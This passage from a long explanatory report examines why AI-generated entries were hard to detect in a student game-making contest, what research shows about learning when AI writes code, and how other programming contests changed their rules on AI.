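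Detectors for prose can use a language model to measure how predictable each word is, since AI tends to choose likely words. This measure is less informative for code, which is predictable whoever writes it. *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (2025) argues that code is probably harder to classify than prose because it lacks many of the nuances of ordinary language.

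School games are especially difficult for style detectors. The programs are often short, which leaves few choices to measure. A correct solution to one of the simplest tasks that Che and colleagues set took 63 lines on average. The programs are also conventional. Godot can insert a ready-made script for moving a character, and thousands of beginners follow the same tutorials, so an honest student's movement code may be almost identical to an agent's. Students can also change names, delete comments and rearrange a few instructions, which alters many of the measurements without affecting the game.

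The fourth reason applies to Scratch, where every block has a fixed shape and wording. Scratch code therefore lacks the indentation, spacing and punctuation that help identify an author in Python. A detector would have to rely on the arrangement of the blocks and the names used in the project, and a child can rename "player_velocity" to "fishspeed" in seconds.

### How often detectors are wrong

*Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI* (2025) summarises a comparison of eight public detectors on 124 student submissions from before ChatGPT and 40 samples written by ChatGPT. The detectors were significantly less accurate on program code and on AI output that had been through a paraphrasing tool. In *Assessing AI Detectors in Identifying AI-Generated Code*, Pan, Shin and colleagues (2024) tested whether ChatGPT could evade detection. They took 5,069 Python solutions written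 by people, prompted ChatGPT in 13 different ways to solve the same problems, and ran five detectors on both sets. The detectors struggled to tell the human solutions from ChatGPT's.

Detectors have improved since then, but new ones still have weaknesses that would have mattered to ACER. *From Tokens to Files* (2026) tested its detector on human code from before AI assistance became widespread. The detector raised few false alarms overall, but in the language where it did worst, the rate was about ten times the average. The paper warns that using one threshold for every language is unfair to people who write in less common ones. Godot's own language, GDScript, is little used outside the engine, so Godot teams could have faced more false accusations than teams using Python.

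The same detector can highlight individual lines or blocks that look AI-written, but much less reliably than it classifies whole files. This was a serious limitation for ACER because it allowed small chunks of AI code, so judges had to know how much of a file AI had written and which parts.

Prose detectors would have been more useful for the design document. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on application essays submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both rarely labelled these essays "AI". When the researchers also counted the label "mixed", for text that seemed partly AI-written, Pangram's false positive rate rose greatly and GPTZero's rose only slightly. GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when they also accepted less confident verdicts.

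ACER could therefore have given some weight to a high-confidence result that AI wrote an entire design document. But it would first have had to test the detectors on children's writing, since a ten-year-old's account of making a game is very different from an application essay. Even a correct result would only have shown whether AI wrote the document, not whether the student made the game. A student might spend ten weeks programming and then have a chatbot write the report because they hate writing, or might generate the game with AI and describe it in their own words.

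### Judging by eye

Teachers are better than chance at recognising AI code, but they make many mistakes. In *Student Mastery or AI Deception* (2023), instructors and teaching assistants judged 32 solutions to four introductory programming assignments, some by students and some by AI. On average they identified 69% of the AI solutions. When they called a solution AI-made, they were right about 75% of the time. Experienced markers did better, but results varied widely between markers, and the study concluded that judging by eye would lead to too many false accusations.

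A marker who has seen a hundred answers to the same exercise knows what students usually write. Challenge judges had a harder task because every entry was a different game. But their task was easier in another way, because professional-looking code stands out more from a ten-year-old than from an undergraduate. That advantage would have been smaller with older teams, and a student could always ask the agent to write like a beginner.

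One instructor interviewed for *Editrail* (2026) said that AI code was often "too beautiful and concise" for a student. But ACER gave secondary teams its top technical mark for elegant code, so a judge who relied on this sign would have been most suspicious of the code that earned that mark. Another instructor said that teachers usually discovered students' use of AI in office hours, when they talked to them about their programs, but ACER's judges had no such conversations.

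*Editrail* also describes students who did not realise that AI had written part of their program. When the coding assistant Copilot added code automatically, some of them mistook it for the instructor's starter code. A Challenge team could have unknowingly broken the disclosure rule in the same way, and a judge who correctly recognised the AI code would still have been wrong to call the team dishonest.

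### ACER's warning signs

In its guidance on AI, the Australian STEM Video Game Challenge gave judges three main signs to look for in the design document. The first was a lack of depth, analysis or critical thinking, but AI can write thorough design documents. Lee and colleagues used AI agents to write the 100 documents for their benchmark, and even the shorter half averaged about 14,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 words. In tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 92.7 out of 100 for its design documents but 34.2 overall, which also counted its games. Claude Opus 5 made the best games but scored 53.9 for its documents.

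Those documents were plans, whereas ACER also wanted students to describe what had happened during development. Still, they give little reason to treat shallow writing as a sign of AI. Many honest children write shallow reports, especially if they would rather be programming, so a judge who relied on this sign would have suspected them and accepted a detailed document written by AI.

The second sign, a lack of personal insights and reflections, is more sensible, because a student who simply asks for "a design document for my ocean game" will probably get something impersonal. But a chatbot can invent personal details on request, such as a little brother who kept getting stuck on level two. Admissions essays are supposed to be personal, yet AI-written ones are widespread, according to the title of the study of GPTZero and Pangram. The title also describes these essays as "penalized", which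 suggests that they do worse on average. This offers some support for ACER's sign, but a judge can't tell from an average difference whether a particular team wrote its own report.

The third sign, a sudden change in style, is the least useful for catching work generated entirely by AI. Such work would probably keep the same style throughout. *Student Mastery or AI Deception* notes that markers often recognise AI solutions by their consistent grammar and level of skill.

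A change of style within a document is more likely when AI wrote only part of it, but it is also likely when four children each wrote a section or a teacher corrected the introduction. Pangram's false alarms with the "mixed" label suggest that such documents are hard to judge even with software. *The Failure of Plagiarism Detection in Competitive Programming* suggests comparing a program with the student's known style instead. A class teacher could do that, but a Challenge judge had no other work by the team to compare it with.

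ACER's advice not to underestimate primary students was sounder than any of the three signs. ACER directed judges to explanations of real student examples on its website, which may have stopped some judges from suspecting a child merely for writing well.

### What a flag would be worth

Even an accurate detector can wrongly flag many teams if most teams are honest. Nobody has published the share of entries that AI generated, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose ACER had received 354 entries, as in 2025, and used a detector that caught 90% of AI-generated entries and wrongly flagged 5% of honest ones. That would be a good detector by the standards of the studies above.

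If 20% of the entries were generated, there would be about 71 generated entries and 283 honest ones. The detector would flag 64 of the generated entries (90%) and 14 of the honest ones (5%), so about 18% of the 78 flagged entries would be honest.

If only 5% were generated, about 18 entries would be generated and 336 would be honest. The detector would flag 16 of the generated entries, but also 17 of the honest ones. About half of the 33 flagged entries would be honest, even though the detector is as accurate as before.

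If *p* is the share of entries that are AI-generated, *d* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of honest entries that it wrongly flags, then the share of flagged entries that are honest is *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *dp*]. This share rises as *p* falls.

The same calculation is possible for people judging by eye. *Student Mastery or AI Deception* gives a catch rate of 69%. If we assume that half of its 32 solutions were by AI, the participants wrongly flagged about 24% of the student work. The table applies both rates to the invented contest.

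| Who checks | Share generated | Generated entries flagged | Honest entries flagged | Honest share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 20% | 64 of 71 | 14 of 283 | 18% |
| Detector | 5% | 16 of 18 | 17 of 336 | 51% |
| Person judging by eye | 20% | 49 of 71 | 67 of 283 | 58% |
| Person judging by eye | 5% | 12 of 18 | 80 of 336 | 87% |

A volunteer who judged by eye as accurately as those instructors would therefore accuse more honest teams than dishonest ones in either case. On these figures, ACER was right to tell judges to give students the benefit of the doubt. Its claim that judging had become harder is also believable, at least for judges who saw only the finished entry.

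Checking each part of an entry separately would produce even more false alarms. In the study of admissions essays, the false positive rate was higher per applicant than per essay, because each applicant submitted several essays. If a game had ten script files and the detector wrongly flagged 5% of human-written files, an honest team would have about a 40% chance of at least one flag, assuming the errors were independent.

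A flag would be more likely to be correct in the final if generated games tended to score well, because they would make up a larger share of the entries there. If half of the 30 finalists had generated their games, the same detector would have flagged 13 or 14 of those 15 teams and, on average, fewer than one of the 15 honest teams. But ACER would have needed some other way to find out that half the finalists had cheated, and it would still have had to talk to each flagged team to learn whether it was honest.

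## Do students learn when AI writes the game?

Even a perfect method of spotting generated games would have dealt with only one of ACER's two complaints. The other was that AI had moved the program away from its mainly educational purpose. Whether that complaint is justified depends on whether students learn much less when AI writes their games than when they write the code themselves.

A finished game does not show whether the student learned from making it. Psychologists distinguish performance, which is how well people do a task at the time, from learning, which is what they can still do later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) applies this distinction to AI and notes that experiments have repeatedly found that people perform better with AI but do no better, or do worse, when they later work without it. To measure learning, researchers have to let some students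 practise with AI, take it away, and then compare them with students who never had it.

### Better practice, worse results

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students in Turkey. Some students practised with a GPT-4 chatbot that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used a GPT-4 tutor that gave hints prepared by teachers instead of solutions. A third group had no AI.

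The chatbot raised students' grades on the practice problems by 48%, and the tutor raised them by 127%. When the students later worked without AI, those who had used the chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. The tutor largely prevented this harm, but its students showed no gain comparable to the one they had made in practice.

The practice grades, like the marks ACER's judges gave games, may reflect work that AI did. In this experiment, the students with better practice grades had learned no more, and in one group they had learned less.

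Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) found a similar effect among programmers. Anthropic, which supported the study, summarises it in *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026). The 52 participants were mostly junior software engineers who used Python regularly but did not know Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for programs that handle several jobs at once. They built two features with Trio, one group by hand and the other with an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. Both groups then took a quiz.

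The engineers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, against 67% for those without it. Anthropic calls this "17% lower", but the average was 17 percentage points lower, or about a quarter. The engineers with AI finished only about two minutes faster, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on debugging questions, which ask what is wrong with a program. Anthropic suggests that the engineers without AI ran into more errors and learned from fixing them.

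The participants were adults who could already program, and they took the quiz right after the task, so the study does not show what they remembered a month later. However, Anthropic sells AI for programming, so it had no commercial reason to want this result. It also expects coding agents to affect learning more strongly than the assistant in the study did. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) also reports that coding agents harm understanding, though they improve productivity. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students did an introductory programming task designed to resemble homework. Those with AI performed better but retained less and felt less ownership of their work.

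### Beginners aged 10 to 17

An older experiment is more encouraging, and its participants were much more like the Challenge's entrants. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), Kazemitabaar, Chow and colleagues taught Python to 69 children aged 10 to 17. None had written text-based code before, but 64 had used a block-based tool such as Scratch. Over seven sessions, they worked through up to 45 small programming tasks, for which 33 of the children could use Codex, an early OpenAI model that turned written requests into code. After each task, all the children had to change the program without AI.

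| Average score | Children with Codex in training | Children without Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Writing programs in training (Codex available to the first group) | 80% | 44% |
| Changing programs in training, no AI | 66% | 58% |
| Writing programs the next day, no AI | 61% | 63% |
| Writing programs a week later, no AI | 59% | 50% |
| Changing programs a week later, no AI | 48% | 35% |

Only the first difference is statistically significant, meaning it is too large to attribute to chance. Codex therefore helped the children a great deal while they had access to it and did them no measurable harm afterwards.

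The averages combine stronger children, who scored higher with Codex, and weaker children, who did not. Among those who had done well on a Scratch test at the start, Codex users scored 86% for writing programs a week later, compared with 63% for those who hadn't used it. Among those who had done badly, Codex users scored 34% and the others 36%. Children who already understood loops and conditions could apparently use the AI's code to learn how to write them in Python. ACER had started the Challenge partly for students who were turning away from STEM, and many of those would probably have been in the weaker half.

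The exercises in changing programs may also explain why Codex did no harm. Kazemitabaar and colleagues acknowledge that children might have learned Python from those exercises instead of from the AI's code. A child who copied a program from Codex had to work out immediately afterwards how it worked. Instructors also sent back wrong answers with comments. A student generating a game at home has no such exercises or feedback, and can ask a coding agent to make changes too.

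### What the newer studies add

Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, combined the results of ten studies of AI and learning to program, with 1,069 participants. Four of the ten involved school-age students. To make the results comparable, the meta-analysis uses a measure called Hedges' *g*. Apart from a small correction, it is

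*g* = (average score with AI − average score without AI) / standard deviation of the scores,

where the standard deviation describes how widely students' scores vary.

Overall, *g* was 0.14, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.47, so the true average effect could be slightly harmful, zero or moderately helpful. It was effectively zero (*g* = −0.06) when students took the exam without AI, but 0.76 when the AI group could keep using it. If the standard deviation were 15 marks, students who had learned with AI would score about one mark lower in the first case and eleven marks higher in the second.

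The first result doesn't support the idea that AI teaches beginners to program, but it also doesn't show that AI generally stops them learning. The second result is weak evidence about learning, because it compares students who had help in the exam with students who did not. Only four of the ten studies were true experiments. None appeared after 2025, so the studies probably reveal little about the coding agents that Challenge entrants could use in 2026.

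In a trial by Bassner and colleagues, which *Knowledge Markers* (2026) summarises, students solved a programming task with a general chatbot, with a tutor that gave advice but not the solution, or with no AI. Both AI groups scored higher on the exercise and were less frustrated, but they learned no more than the group without AI.

Studies outside programming have found clearer benefits. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Some of the students could use AI for this, but none could use it on the two tests that followed. On the first test, taken immediately afterwards, students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead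 of the others, who averaged 50.0%.

Two features of this experiment may explain why its result was different. Both groups spent the same amount of time learning, so students with AI could put the time they saved on writing into reading and searching. A student who generates a game in an evening is more likely to spend the rest of the ten weeks on something else. The tests also covered facts and concepts, which a chatbot can explain. Students have to practise programming to learn it, and they miss that practice when a coding agent writes the code.

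The meta-analysis *Does Generative Artificial Intelligence Improve Students' Higher-Order Thinking?* is more favourable. Across 29 experiments and quasi-experiments, it found an average effect of 0.609 on skills such as critical thinking. The effect was 0.863 for students who were good at managing their own learning and 0.284 for those who were not. Most ten-year-olds are still learning to plan and check their own work, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to the Challenge's younger entrants.

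The largest recent trial with school students compared two ways of teaching with AI. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed results for 770 students who took a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. All of them had a chatbot instructed not to give the answer until the student had made a substantial effort. Half worked through problems in a fixed order, while an algorithm chose the difficulty of each new problem for the rest.

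The second group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam taken without any devices. The difference was 0.215 among beginners and close to zero among students who already knew some Python. The two groups completed about the same number of problems, but the second spent more time on them and made more attempts. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether the chatbot itself helped. The results suggest that beginners benefit from software that keeps them working on a problem for longer, whereas a coding agent usually shortens the time they spend on it.

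### Which uses of AI help

In its account of the Trio study, Anthropic groups the engineers who had AI by how they used it, based on their screen recordings. Those who had AI write all the code, or relied on it to fix their bugs, averaged less than 40% on the quiz. Those who asked about concepts, or asked for explanations along with the code, averaged at least 65%. Two engineers had AI generate the code and then questioned it until they understood the result. Apart from those questions, they worked almost exactly like the engineers who had delegated everything, but they scored much better.

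These groups had two to seven members each. The engineers chose their own approach, so perhaps the more curious ones would have done better on the quiz anyway. Contractor and Reyes found a similar pattern in their students' ChatGPT logs, but their finding has the same weakness. Students who had AI draft their essays got higher marks for those essays, but not for the ones they wrote unaided a week later.

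*How Novices Use LLM-Based Code Generators to Solve CS1 Coding Tasks* (Kazemitabaar, Ericson and colleagues, 2023) compared four ways that children using Codex wrote programs. It recorded how well each program worked and how well the child could then change it without AI.

| How the child wrote the program | Score for the program | Score for changing it |
|---|---|---|
| One request to AI for the whole program | 96% | 62% |
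| Several requests, one for each part | 76% | 55% |
| Partly by hand, partly with AI | 77% | 73% |
| Entirely by hand | 63% | 73% |

Children who asked for the whole program at once produced the best programs but had more trouble changing them. Those who combined their own code with AI-written code did as well at changing programs as those who had used no AI. The children chose their own approach, and the link between that choice and their later test scores was too weak to rule out chance.

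The combined approach is close to ACER's rule that students could use small chunks of AI code within their own. ACER also encouraged students to explain how and why they had modified the AI's output, which is hard to do without studying it. So these rules were fairly good teaching advice, even though judges could not enforce them.

The evidence gives less support to ACER's other example, using AI to find and fix bugs. The engineers with AI fell furthest behind on debugging, and the four who mainly used AI to solve their bugs were slow and scored low. ACER could have told students to try to find a bug themselves first, and then to ask AI why the program was failing instead of asking for a corrected version. A mentor could encourage this at a lunchtime session, but a judge could not tell whether students had done it.

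Software can enforce such habits more reliably. The Turkish tutor and the Taipei chatbot both held back answers. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a similar British trial, in which 165 secondary students received mathematics tutoring. Students supported by an AI model that Google had trained for teaching solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for those who had only human tutors. But Google helped run the trial, and a student who wants a finished game can easily close the tutor and open an ordinary chatbot.

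In *Learning to Program Alongside AI*, Graßl (2026) surveyed 84 German students aged 16 to 19 at software workshops, where some teams made small games. Although these students were keen enough to attend, many said they put AI code into their programs without fully understanding it.

It is also hard to tell from the work which students have learned. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. It assumes that two programmers can produce the same work with AI and end up with different skills, depending on whether AI replaced their practice or added to it. Ordinary users improved more slowly when their practice records showed a stronger AI-related pattern, but this was not true of users who also appeared on the rosters of two elite international contests. This is a correlation, but it matches the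 finding that Codex helped the stronger children most.

### Planning, teamwork and persistence

Students in the Challenge had to program, plan a project, share out the work, write about it and keep going for weeks. AI might affect each of these differently.

Persistence seems the most at risk. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises three experiments by Liu and colleagues (2026) in which AI help improved people's performance in mathematics and reading, but when they had to continue without it, they gave up more readily and did worse. However, the children who had used Codex were more eager to keep learning to program than those who had not, and Contractor and Reyes's students enjoyed their task more with AI. A student who would have abandoned a game in the third week might finish it with AI's help. The Taipei trial measured persistence over about five months, longer than a Challenge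 project, but all its students had a chatbot, so it cannot show whether AI makes students more or less likely to stick with a long project.

Teamwork could suffer if one student with a coding agent can do the programmer's, artist's and composer's jobs. Graßl found that boys used AI for programming more often, while girls were more sceptical of it and put more emphasis on working with peers. A contest that rewarded heavy AI use might therefore have weakened the teamwork that some girls valued.

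However, teams can work together while using AI. Gama, Calegario and Jackson (2025), in *Can you feel the vibes?*, studied a one-day event where beginners and mixed teams made software by describing what they wanted. The teams quickly built working demonstrations, and people from different disciplines could contribute. They concluded that such events can help people learn if the organisers help participants think of alternatives and judge the AI's output. This is about the closest the research comes to a school contest with unlimited AI. But the study relied on observation, a survey and interviews, so it can't show what participants could do afterwards on their own.

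### Did the Challenge teach these things?

People who complain that AI undermined the contest's purpose assume that the contest had been achieving it. ACER's *Students level up their skills through video game design* says the Challenge helps students develop many STEM skills. As evidence, it cites the views of a panel from the games and technology industries and a total of more than 10,000 participants. That total shows the contest was popular, but not how much students learned.

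David Jeffery, the Brisbane mentor, gave Teacher more specific examples. He had seen students who called themselves bad at maths "feverishly crunching the numbers" to make gravity work in their games. Branching, where a program does one thing or another depending on a condition, made sense to them once their game had to check whether Pac-Man had eaten the power pill. Jeffery believes students learn best when they need a skill immediately for a goal of their own. If he is right, a coding agent removes much of the reason to learn, because a student who wants gravity in a game can now ask the agent for it.

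Teacher magazine's *Extending students in STEM through game development* quotes another mentor, Ben Wynne, who taught Year 6 in Western Australia. Wynne saw his job as breaking the project into manageable steps and checking in often. This must have helped students finish, but it also meant an adult did some of the planning the contest was supposed to teach.

The same article interviews Maxwell Arch and Jade Short, who first entered in 2018 and won a category in 2021 with their game *Murus*. They said the contest taught them time management and started their work together, and they hoped to make *Murus* their first commercial game. But Short had already tried game development before the 2018 contest, so the Challenge may have attracted student game developers as much as it produced them.

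Magazines also seldom interview teams that gave up. Jeffery warned that many teams never finish. His school's first team had nothing to submit, but it was eager to try again.

ACER does not appear to have published a study comparing entrants with similar students who did not enter. As an educational research organisation, it was well placed to test entrants' programming and planning before and after the contest, and to give the same tests to students at schools that planned to enter the following year. The judges' scores cannot replace such a study because they measured the finished work.

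Students who spent ten weeks writing a program very likely learned some programming. Benefits to planning, teamwork and persistence are also plausible, but the evidence for them is testimony from the organiser, enthusiastic mentors and successful entrants. Nobody measured these benefits, so nobody can say how much AI reduced them.

### Do children still need to learn to code?

If AI will do most programming, it may not matter that students who rely on it don't learn to program. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, took roughly this view at the World Government Summit in Dubai in February 2024. He said the usual advice that every child should learn to program was almost the opposite of the truth, because people would soon instruct computers in ordinary language. He said children would do better to become experts in fields such as biology, manufacturing or farming.

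The Raspberry Pi Foundation, a British computing education charity, argued the opposite in a 2025 position paper, *Why kids still need to learn to code in the age of AI*. It said the world would still need skilled programmers to direct AI and check its work, and that learning to code was still an essential part of learning to program. It also described coding as a form of literacy that gives young people some control over a digital world. Both sides have an interest in the answer, since Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on and the foundation runs coding programmes for children.

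They disagree partly about whether people will need to understand the code that AI writes. Maier and colleagues side with the foundation, arguing that AI makes it more important to be able to evaluate and reason about code, and that students may lose these abilities by relying on AI. This argument was stronger when AI code often failed. Coding agents can now test and correct much of their own work, which makes Huang's prediction about jobs look better than it did in 2024. Somebody still has to notice when a program does the wrong thing, but that person may not need to read the code.

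The foundation's argument about literacy depends less on the job market. Schools still teach arithmetic although everyone has a calculator, because children who understand numbers can tell when an answer is absurd. Coding may similarly teach children to break a problem into steps and say exactly what they mean. The experiments on AI don't show whether it does, because they test whether students learned to program, not how much that helps them later.

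Even if children should learn biology instead of Python, as Huang believes, having AI generate an entire game would not teach them biology. A contest about the ocean could let AI write the code and reward teams for what they found out about reefs or tides. But a student who asked AI for the facts as well as the code would practise neither subject.

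## What happened at contests that changed their rules

A year and a half before ACER closed the Challenge, a Canadian programming contest found that many entrants had submitted work that was not their own. It has since held another season. Other student contests changed their format or wrote rules on AI, and they also continued. Their experience helps show whether ACER had a practical alternative to closing.

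### The Canadian Computing Competition

The Canadian Computing Competition (CCC) is a three-hour programming test that students usually take at their own schools each February. The University of Waterloo's Centre for Education in Mathematics and Computing (CEMC) runs it. Students work alone on five problems, each worth 15 points, and submit their programs to an online grader. They can enter at Junior or Senior level. About 20 of the best Senior students go on to the Canadian Computing Olympiad, a week-long event at the university where CEMC chooses Canada's team for the International Olympiad in Informatics.

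CEMC did not publish official results for 2025. Look's *University of Waterloo withholds prestigious coding competition results over suspected AI cheating* (2025) quotes the contest's co-chairs, who wrote that "many students submitted code that they did not write themselves" and had relied on forbidden help. They added that a ranking would not be "equitable, fair, or accurate", according to Slashdot's *Canadian University Cancels Coding Competition Over Suspected AI Cheating*. The rules banned AI and other external tools. The university would not say on the record how many students had cheated or what they had used, so AI is the likely but unconfirmed cause.

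A strong result can help students get into Waterloo's computing programmes, and one entrant told Look that employers often consider it too. The same student thought the decision would hurt Grade 12 students most, because they could not try again the next year.

The cheating happened even though the contest banned AI and teachers supervised it. The student recalled one teacher watching eight entrants, with little to stop them from opening websites or bringing in code. Another student, who had taken the test in 2022 and 2023, said students could now use the coding assistant Copilot to cheat without leaving the program they were working in. A supervised session for the Challenge would have had the same weakness unless the teacher could see every screen.

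CEMC withheld the results but still held the next stage. Its *2025 Canadian Computing Olympiad Summary* (2025) shows that the olympiad took place at the university from 26 to 30 May, with medals based on both rounds. CEMC was apparently willing to use some students' scores from the school round, although it would not publish a full ranking.

### The Canadian contest a year later

The test returned in 2026 with the same basic format. The main addition was screen recording, which CEMC made optional because schools' equipment varies so much. It strongly recommended recording students who hoped to reach the olympiad. Schools were to keep the files for a month and send them only on request. CEMC could still invite students without recordings, but warned that it would be more likely to disqualify them if it found evidence of rule-breaking.

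This arrangement saves a lot of work because CEMC has to watch only the few recordings it asks for, even though schools may record hundreds of students. The technical demands were also modest: one image of the screen every two seconds, no sound, and a file of less than 500 megabytes for the whole test.

CEMC also stopped publishing the names of the best Junior students. It described that level as an individual challenge for those who choose it, and it did not mention cheating. Senior students could still earn a place on a public honour roll.

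CEMC published the results this time. Its *Canadian Computing Competition Results Booklet* (2026) lists 3,421 Junior and 2,439 Senior entrants. The Senior scores are some evidence that few students had AI do the whole test. The average was under 16 out of 75, and only one student reached the top official score of 69. On the hardest problem, students who scored above zero averaged 1.12 points out of 15. A strong AI model could probably have done much better by February 2026. However, CEMC may have removed some cheats before it calculated the averages, and a careful cheat would not have submitted a perfect paper.

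The Junior scores are harder to interpret. In the official ranking, 176 students tied for first place with full marks, and only 57 scored between 67 and 74. Some of the 176 may have used AI. But students in any grade can enter at either level, so good programmers who chose the easier test would produce the same pattern. CEMC did not need to settle the question because there was no Junior honour roll.

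The on-site olympiad took place again from 25 to 29 May, according to CEMC's *2026 Canadian Computing Olympiad Summary* (2026). The contest recovered from a season without results, but this does not prove that its new measures stopped the cheating.

### The USA Computing Olympiad

The USA Computing Olympiad (USACO) chooses the American team for the same international event. Its regular contests are harder to protect because students can take them online at home. Students move up through four divisions, from bronze to platinum, by scoring well.

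For the 2023–24 season, USACO stated in its rules that generative AI was prohibited, and it barred American students from hiding their location. It also introduced "certified" scores, which carried more weight, for platinum students who started within 15 minutes of the contest opening. It gave academic integrity as the reason for these changes. Starting together leaves less time for solutions to leak between students, but it doesn't prevent them from using a chatbot during the contest.

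An opinion piece in the school newspaper The Saratoga Falcon argues that cheating continued and pushed up the scores needed for promotion. It says determined cheats could also get around two other countermeasures: software that compares students' programs with one another, and text in the problems meant to trip up AI systems. It calls for supervised contests. The piece gives no count of cheats, so it mainly shows that some students had lost confidence in the results.

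USACO made a larger change for 2025–26, holding three online contests and replacing the fourth with a supervised, invitation-only final on 28 March 2026. According to USACO's *US Open / EGOI Selection Contest* (2026), American students needed at least two certified scores, and ideally three, for an invitation. USACO now certified scores in gold as well as platinum, while bronze and silver ran as before. It also moved most platinum students back to gold, so they had to earn their place again.

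It said the new format was meant to make students earn honours each year, as in other science olympiads, instead of keeping platinum status forever. It did not blame AI for the change. Given the 2023 changes, AI may well have been another reason, but that is a guess.

USACO completed the season and chose students for the May training camp mainly on their results in the final, according to *2025-2026 Finalists Announced* (2026). It called the year "somewhat transitional" and said it might give the final even more weight. The announcement does not compare students' online scores with their supervised ones, which would have been the best test of how much the final was needed.

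The change put some honest students at a disadvantage. In Harker Aquila's *Programming Club gears up for USACO amid contest rules rewrite*, a student who wrote practice problems for the club said that younger students hoping to move up from the gold division now had to compete against people who had already reached platinum.

USACO relies on volunteers, as ACER did for its judging, so relying on volunteers does not by itself rule out a supervised final. USACO's approach concentrates checking on the students with the most at stake and largely trusts beginners to follow the rules. The suggestion that ACER interview only its finalists would do the same.

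### Advent of Code and its leaderboard

In 2025, after ten years, Eric Wastl removed the worldwide leaderboard from Advent of Code, his free series of programming puzzles published each December. He said the leaderboard caused stress for him and many users, that some people had attacked the website, and that others wrongly decided they were bad programmers because they were slow. His explanation did not mention AI, although Advent of Code is sometimes cited as another contest that AI damaged.

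AI had caused trouble on the leaderboard before. In 2023 Wastl asked people not to use AI to solve the puzzles until each day's leaderboard was full, according to Wikipedia's *Advent of Code*. AI may have been part of what he called an "ever-growing problem", but he did not state it as his reason.

People kept solving the puzzles without a worldwide ranking. More than 220,000 users completed at least half of the first day's puzzle, and about 25,000 completed at least half of the last day's (Advent of Code, 2025). Wastl advises against using AI on the puzzles and compares it to sending a friend to the gym in your place. He lets private groups set the rules for their own leaderboards. This approach suits people who already enjoy programming, but it might not keep a ten-year-old who needs a competition to get started.

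### The Games for Change Student Challenge

The closest comparison is the Student Challenge, in which young people also make games over several months. Games for Change, an American nonprofit, has run it for more than a decade. Entrants work alone or in teams of up to four on a social theme, such as hunger or resilience. Games for Change's *Big Ideas Start Young* (2025) reports that the programme has produced more than 6,600 student games and that entrants work on their games from November to April for the 2026 contest.

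Like ACER, Games for Change allows AI if students disclose it, but its penalty for hiding AI is much harsher. Under its *Student Challenge Competition Handbook 2025* (2024), students had to answer a question about AI when they submitted their game, and the organiser would automatically disqualify an entry if it found undisclosed use. ACER asked students to mention AI in a long design document and told judges to respond gently to doubtful work.

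Games for Change's *Competition FAQs* for the 2026 season also prohibit four uses of AI. Students may not submit a project in which AI created the game design, story or "gameplay functions". They may not present AI content as entirely human work, copy AI text or pictures and call them their own, or generate a finished game without doing any work themselves. The fourth ban covers the wholly generated entries that the Reddit user described at the Challenge. The first ban is less clear, because a few lines of code that make a character jump could count as a gameplay function.

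These rules have the same weakness as ACER's, because they can be enforced only if somebody discovers that a student broke them. The handbook describes three rounds of judging, with scores from games professionals and experts on the themes, but mentions no interview or check on authorship. Judges score each game on its use of the theme, its gameplay, its look and how fun it is. Storyboards and other records of the work are optional. If anything, Games for Change's judges had less evidence than ACER's, who received a design document with every game and could read the code unless the platform hid it.

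The contest has nevertheless grown. G4C Learn (2026), the organiser's education newsletter, reports 1,283 submissions from 53 countries in the 2025–26 season, up 29.3%, which implies about 990 the year before. It mentions no trouble with AI, but an organiser would be unlikely to bring that up in a newsletter inviting families to an awards ceremony.

The growth is less impressive given that the 2026 contest also admitted people aged 19 to 25, while the 2025 contest was for school students up to about 18. The total includes character drawings, tabletop games and trailers as well as video games, and the 2025 handbook didn't list trailers as an award category. AI may also have made it easier to enter. The figures show that an organiser can keep a disclosure rule and attract more entries, but not whether entrants made the games themselves.

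Games for Change also had more reason than ACER to worry about cheating. Its *2026 Student Challenge Competition* (2025) offers a $10,000 scholarship for the best digital game in each of two age brackets. Either the organiser has seen less cheating than ACER did, or it is more willing to tolerate some.

It has since opened its 2027 contest and lowered the minimum age from 10 to 8, according to Games for Change. The contest accepts students from around the world, so it could suit some of the Challenge's younger entrants. Entries close on 29 March 2027.

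### A supervised contest in Australia

ProgComp, an Australian programming contest for high schools run by the University of New South Wales, has much stricter rules. The *ProgComp Rules* describe two rounds in which teams of up to three solve as many set tasks as they can. Each team has a supervisor, who must report any absences to the organisers.

UNSW says that using a large language model to answer questions means immediate disqualification. Students may use ordinary programming aids such as IntelliSense, which suggests how to complete a piece of code, but not AI tools such as GitHub Copilot. During the contest they may consult books and notes, but nobody outside the team except the supervisor, judges and organisers.

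Each team also has to share one computer. This makes supervision easier, because an adult watching six teams has six computers to check instead of eighteen. The rule would also suit a short game-making session at a school. But UNSW's rules don't show how well its attempts to prevent cheating work.

### Why tests are easier to protect

The contests differ in ways that affect which of their remedies ACER could have used.

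| Contest | Task | Supervision | Money and people | What students can win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
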